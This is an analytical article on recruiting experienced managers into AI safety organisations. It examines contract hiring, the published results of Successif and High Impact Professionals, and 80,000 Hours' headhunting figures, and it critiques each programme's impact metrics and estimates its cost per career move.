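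Candidates can overcome some of this by publishing their views, since several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that they find it easier to advance people who have written about AI safety. Employers could also give each finalist ten pages on what the organisation believes and ask for a draft budget. This would test whether someone can reason from unfamiliar assumptions, which is closer to the job than already knowing them.

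### Contracts, reading time and narrower jobs

Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that contract work is an underused, low-risk option. The employer sees how someone works before committing to them, and the contractor gains context and contacts. One commenter on Gergo's post connects lobbyists with 20 to 40 years' experience to organisations that need help with a particular policy. If the match is poor, the lobbyist moves on with no hard feelings. Marais, who is moving into AI safety, also thinks short contracts suit both sides and has suggested asking people who hire what stops them using freelancers.

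Testing senior managers through contract work is difficult because many already have full-time jobs. A contract also usually covers a defined task, such as redesigning a pay scale, and success at it is weak evidence that someone could stand in for the chief executive. A longer contract as interim head of operations would be a better test.

For permanent hires, recruiting first and teaching later is less risky if the employer sets aside time for the teaching. A new head of operations could spend a day a week for three months, or about 13 working days in total, reading and talking to researchers. Meanwhile, a colleague who knows the field could review any decision that depends on the field's priorities. Gergo suggests a similar pairing for new projects, in which experienced newcomers team up with younger people who know the community but can't yet raise money for anything ambitious.

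Employers can also define the job more narrowly. 80,000 Hours expects a lower bar for well-scoped work such as building human resources or IT systems. Joping Chai, a panellist at the 2026 event *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, worked at a consultancy, an online retailer and Singapore's Public Service Division before becoming people and operations manager at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. Small organisations without enough work for a full-time finance or human resources manager could share one. Someone hired into a narrower job could take on broader decisions as they learn the field, and the employer wouldn't have to decide when hiring them how far they can rise.

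## What Successif and High Impact Professionals do, and their results

Two nonprofits help experienced people move into jobs of this kind. Successif advises people who want to work on the risks of AI, and High Impact Professionals (HIP) runs a career programme that covers several causes. Both are free. Their published figures show that many people want to move, but give little idea of how many managers AI safety organisations have gained.

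### Successif

Successif started in May 2022 under the name EA Pathfinder. Its founders thought that many mid-career and senior people shared EA's values but lacked good information about where they could help, and that most careers advice was for young people. By mid-2023 it had 102 former advisees, whose interests ranged from AI to animal welfare.

That autumn Successif shifted its focus to AI and reserved most of its one-to-one advice for people who wanted to work on AI risk. It expected the risks to arrive soon and saw growing political interest in AI safety. It argued that mid-career people could start work without years of study and were better qualified to manage others and mentor less experienced colleagues.

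Successif offers its advisees a skills assessment, individual mentoring, workshops, mock interviews, a peer group and introductions to employers. It also keeps a database of useful jobs, with the skills each requires and the questions interviewers often ask. It published only part of the database, to avoid helping people with no interest in impact get the same jobs.

The four training tracks Successif announced in 2023 covered media advocacy, policy advocacy, policy analysis and governance research, and none taught management. A newer course, *AI Policy Strategy Fellowship (2026)*, lasts 17 weeks and is also about policy. Leaving out management makes some sense, since experienced managers already know how to manage and mainly lack context. But the 2023 tracks mostly taught skills such as negotiating or writing opinion pieces, and Successif left the subject matter of AI policy to other organisations.

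Much of the advisers' work is encouragement. Successif wrote in 2023 that a surprising number of people only needed someone to tell them "yes". A commenter who had worked at places that offered management coaching warned that people often feel much improved by it, which is different from being demonstrably better managers. Another commenter asked for data on what the programme had achieved.

There is still little data. Successif's *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising*, published in July 2025, reports over 400 sessions with more than 200 people. It also describes four advisees who changed both field and occupation. A consultant became a research manager at a technical AI safety organisation, and a digital designer became a project director at another. An AI governance think tank offered a school principal a job as research manager, and a technical organisation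 offered an engineer one in communications.

Three of those four jobs involve managing projects or research, so AI safety employers sometimes hire outsiders for such work. But Successif picked the examples, and there seems to be no public total of its placements, either overall or in management.

Without a total count of the career changes Successif has caused, outsiders can't judge what its funding has achieved. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended two grants to Successif worth $778,570, and later added $1,149,000 over two years. These grants would come to about $96,000 per move if 20 people had changed careers because of Successif, or about $32,000 if 60 had. Either could be a reasonable price for a good head of operations, but a poor one for someone who would have moved anyway.

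### RAISEimpact

Successif also helps managers who already work in AI safety. Good Ventures' *Successif — AI Safety Management Consulting* (2025) records a $227,000 grant in June 2025 for RAISEimpact, a consulting programme. RAISEimpact's consultants work with an organisation's leaders to find what is holding it back, then help them improve its leadership, management or culture.

This largely avoids the problem of context. A researcher who became a manager last year knows the field, and may mostly need to learn how to delegate or deal with a colleague who is doing badly. The grant is also small. For comparison, 80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead* (2026), a job advertisement, lists a salary of $182,000 to $211,000 for one post in San Francisco. RAISEimpact would be good value if it made even a handful of managers noticeably better, but the grant description covers its aims, not its results.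 Consulting also does not increase the number of managers.

### High Impact Professionals

High Impact Professionals first worked on fundraising inside companies. In 2023 it turned to careers and launched the Impact Accelerator Program and the Talent Directory.

High Impact Professionals (HIP) runs the six-week Impact Accelerator Program. According to its *Applications Open for the Impact Accelerator Program*, participants spend two to three hours a week on reading and tasks, plus an hour and a half in a group session. They write a career plan, present their obstacles to the group and start acting on the plan. Further sessions follow after the programme ends. HIP looks for "EA-aligned" professionals who don't yet work at an organisation it considers high-impact, so a capable manager who has never heard of effective altruism is unlikely to apply.

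The Talent Directory is a searchable list of people who want such jobs. High Impact Professionals reported that by the end of 2025 the directory held more than 4,500 people, and more than 290 organisations had signed up. Employers can also add finalists they liked but didn't hire, so that other employers can benefit from the selection work already done. When High Impact Professionals described this scheme in 2025, about 40 organisations had shared over 200 finalists.

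HIP then knew of 22 hires through the directory, and suspected that others had gone unreported. Two of the earlier hires came from an operations hiring round at Family Empowerment Media, which called the directory its best source of strong candidates. This shows that a shared directory can fill operations jobs, but Family Empowerment Media is a family planning charity, so it can hire people who know nothing about AI.

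### How HIP calculates its multiplier

For 2025, HIP claimed more than 50 career transitions, about 70 new pledges to give to charity and $2.5 million of impact that would not have happened without its programmes. It called this a 16.2-fold multiplier. Dividing $2.5 million by 16.2 gives about $154,000, which is presumably what HIP spent. That is plausible, since HIP had earlier estimated its budget for the year at $136,000 to $232,000.

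Most of the $2.5 million probably comes from career changes. HIP estimates what a person's work in the new job is worth per year. It then makes deductions for the individual counterfactual, which presumably covers what would have happened if this person hadn't taken the job, and for the chance that the person would have moved without HIP. It adds up the result over two and a half years, or the length of the contract if that is shorter.

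Suppose a job is worth $100,000 a year, half of that value depends on having this person in it, and HIP deserves 40% of the credit for the move. The claimed impact is then $100,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 2.5, or $50,000, and 50 such moves make $2.5 million. These inputs are invented, but they show that HIP doesn't need to claim an extravagant impact for each person. The total also depends heavily on guesswork. If HIP deserved 10% of the credit instead of 40%, the same 50 moves would be worth $625,000 and the multiplier would be about four.

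Some of HIP's choices are cautious. It counts nothing after two and a half years, although many people stay longer, and it has removed a few previously counted transitions that never happened. But the multiplier appears to leave out the time spent by participants and by the volunteers who run almost all the groups. The 216 participants in the three rounds of 2025 would have spent roughly 5,000 hours on the programme. At $50 an hour, that time is worth $250,000, which is more than HIP's own costs. Including it would cut the multiplier to about six.

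Part of the total also comes from donations rather than jobs. HIP expected the pledges alone to move more money than it spends in a year, so these donations account for at least one of the 16.2.

### The number of people who moved

The counts of people who changed careers depend on fewer assumptions. The first count comes from a funding appeal, High Impact Professionals' *Impact Accelerator Program*. Later counts come from the organisation's calls for applicants, such as *Applications Open for Impact Accelerator Program*, published after the fourth round.

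| Rounds included | Participants | Moved to a "high-impact" career | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two | 49 | 16 | 33% |
| First four | 143 | 38 | 27% |
| First seven, February 2026 | 359 | 76 | 21% |
| First seven, May 2026 | 359 | 79 | 22% |
| First nine, August 2026 | 569 | 97 | 17% |

Between the fourth round and May 2026, the programme gained 216 participants and recorded 41 more moves, a rate of 19%. This probably overstates the rate for the newer participants, because some of the 41 people who moved had joined earlier. HIP reported in 2025 that 43 of its 2024 participants had moved, and its 2023 pilot had produced another five. The first four rounds therefore account for 48 moves instead of 38, which leaves about 31 for the latest 216 participants, or 14%. This figure is approximate because HIP has revised its counts and has given the number of 2024 participants as both 122 and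 130.

The share could have fallen without the programme getting worse, because changing careers takes time and a growing programme always has many recent participants. Suppose that in every round 10% of people move within three months and 30% within 18 months. Once 100 people have had 18 months, the programme reports 30%. If it then takes on 200 more and counts again three months later, it reports 50 moves out of 300, or 17%.

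HIP's dates fit this explanation. The ninth round began in the week of 13 July 2026, according to High Impact Professionals' *Applications Open for HIP’s Impact Accelerator Program*, so its members had barely finished when HIP published the August count. But late moves may not explain the whole gap. HIP's total for the 359 people in the first seven rounds rose by only three between the February count in High Impact Professionals' *Applications Open for Impact Accelerator Program* and the May count. HIP may also have become less selective as it grew, or the job market may have become harder. A table that followed each round separately for 18 months would settle much of this.

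The number of participants who moved does not show how many did so because of the programme. People who sign up for six weeks of career planning already want to move, and some would have done so without help. If 12% of the 569 participants would have moved anyway, the programme caused only 29 of the 97 moves. If 5% would have, it caused about 69. HIP could get a better estimate by following applicants who narrowly missed a place.

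Some job-training programmes do make such comparisons. Generation's *Global Impact Report 2025* (2026) compares its graduates' incomes with those of similar people who didn't take part, and reports a return of three to seven times the cost across six countries. People who enrol may be more determined than those who don't, so the comparison is imperfect. Generation also has an easier task, because 90% of its learners start unemployed and it can measure success in wages.

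HIP decides what counts as a high-impact career. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who gave $50 to the programme, called 16 moves out of 49 extremely impressive but wasn't sure he would agree with HIP's definition. Another donor asked whether more people already wanted these jobs than could get them. Nina Friedrich, HIP's executive director, replied that in senior hiring the best candidate is often much better than the next one, and that participants also start organisations or join boards. If Friedrich is right, adding one strong candidate to a hiring round is very valuable, but most of that benefit disappears when the runner-up would have been nearly as good.

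The bigger problem for AI safety is that HIP also covers global health, animal welfare and other causes, and doesn't divide its running totals by cause or type of job. The employers it names include GiveWell and Malaria Consortium alongside MATS. Giving What We Can's *High Impact Professionals* repeats a total of 88 transitions across causes, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Giving What We Can doesn't evaluate individual charities. If a third of the 97 moves were into AI safety and a quarter of those were into management, the programme would have supplied eight managers in about three years. HIP's main AI example may be an excellent result, but the person wasn't new to the field. They had left AI safety for three years to focus on meditation, then found contract work with Utah's Office of AI Policy and later co-founded Eleos AI, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems.

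### What candidates go through

Even experienced people can spend a long time trying to move. Jim Chapman, in *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact*, describes starting in 2023 as a 57-year-old urban planning consultant with 30 years of leadership experience, who had last applied for a job in 1994. By the end of 2024, Chapman had spent about 740 hours (more than 18 full working weeks) on courses, conferences, meetings with some 140 people and only 21 job applications.

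Successif similarly tells advisees to expect hundreds of competitors, sometimes over a thousand, and to spend more time meeting people than filling in application forms. One advisee talked to about 100 people before a referral led to a job. Another offered management and evaluation help to four organisations, none of which had advertised for it, and eventually joined an advisory board. Both approaches seem sensible for someone who has the time, but they suit a manager with a demanding job and a family much less well.

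The interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety* suggest that these experiences are common among people who try to enter the field. The 18 professionals interviewed had 15 years of experience on average, and most had put hundreds of hours into applications, courses and unpaid work. Three had won grants or paid fellowships to support their career change. Seven no longer felt they could keep going, and five had put their energy into their own projects.

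Candidates complained most about not knowing what employers wanted. Nine couldn't tell which parts of their record mattered, and seven said the field should fix its lack of useful feedback. Some found advertisements that combined several jobs or used titles that meant nothing in their own profession. One completed weeks of tests, then met a final interviewer who hadn't seen the results. Advisers can explain unfamiliar job titles, but only employers can make sure their interviewers see test results.

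Employers had complaints too. Some received CVs that matched the advertisement so closely they could hardly be genuine, and one recruiter had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. But another hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage. If that is typical, some employers have more good candidates than they can assess, and sending them more would help little.

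The study can't show how often people succeed, because its interviewers didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking.

### Advising and headhunting

Advisers start with a person who wants a new job, whereas headhunters start with a vacancy and can approach a good manager who isn't looking. Successif offers some headhunting, and the EA Forum's description of Successif includes a concierge service for senior people, but the figures on headhunting come from 80,000 Hours.

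De Santis (2026) explains in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that a hiring manager says what the organisation needs, an AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 people, and a headhunter refines the list. In the second quarter of 2026, the team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations working on AI. Since 2025, it has helped place more than 40 people in jobs of all kinds.

About half the people employers eventually hired in these searches had never been in the database, and for the most important searches the share was closer to two-thirds. 80,000 Hours estimates a one-in-six chance that the eventual hire was on the list it sent. These estimates imply that when the eventual hire was in the database, 80,000 Hours listed them only about a third of the time. Adding every missing person without improving the matching would raise the chance of listing the eventual hire from one in six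 to one in three. Perfect matching within the present database would raise it to one in two. So 80,000 Hours has at least as much to gain from knowing its candidates better as from adding names.

The success rate may not have changed much. In 2019 and 2020, 80,000 Hours drew up lists for roughly 174 roles, and employers hired about 23 people from them, or 13%. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, and neither proves that the list led to the hire, because the employer may already have known the person. A better measure of what headhunters add is the number of people employers contacted but hadn't known about before. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* counts 647 of these in the last quarter of 2025, though few of them can have been hired, given the total of just over 40 placements.

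The missing half could be managers from ordinary companies, or AI safety insiders who never gave 80,000 Hours their details. The database probably leans towards people who have already used the organisation's advice or job board. Its plans for expansion include partnerships with fellowships and training programmes, which would add more people who already know the field. A headhunter looking for a good operations director at a hospital or a logistics firm would have to search well outside these groups and then persuade the person to take the job.

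Candidates still have a much better chance of getting a job when a headhunter approaches them than when they apply openly. Hiring managers contacted people suggested by 80,000 Hours more than 2,000 times in those 187 searches. If every search ended in a hire and one hire in six came from these suggestions, that would be about 31 jobs, or one for every 65 contacts. By comparison, the employer that received 670 applications had one job to offer.
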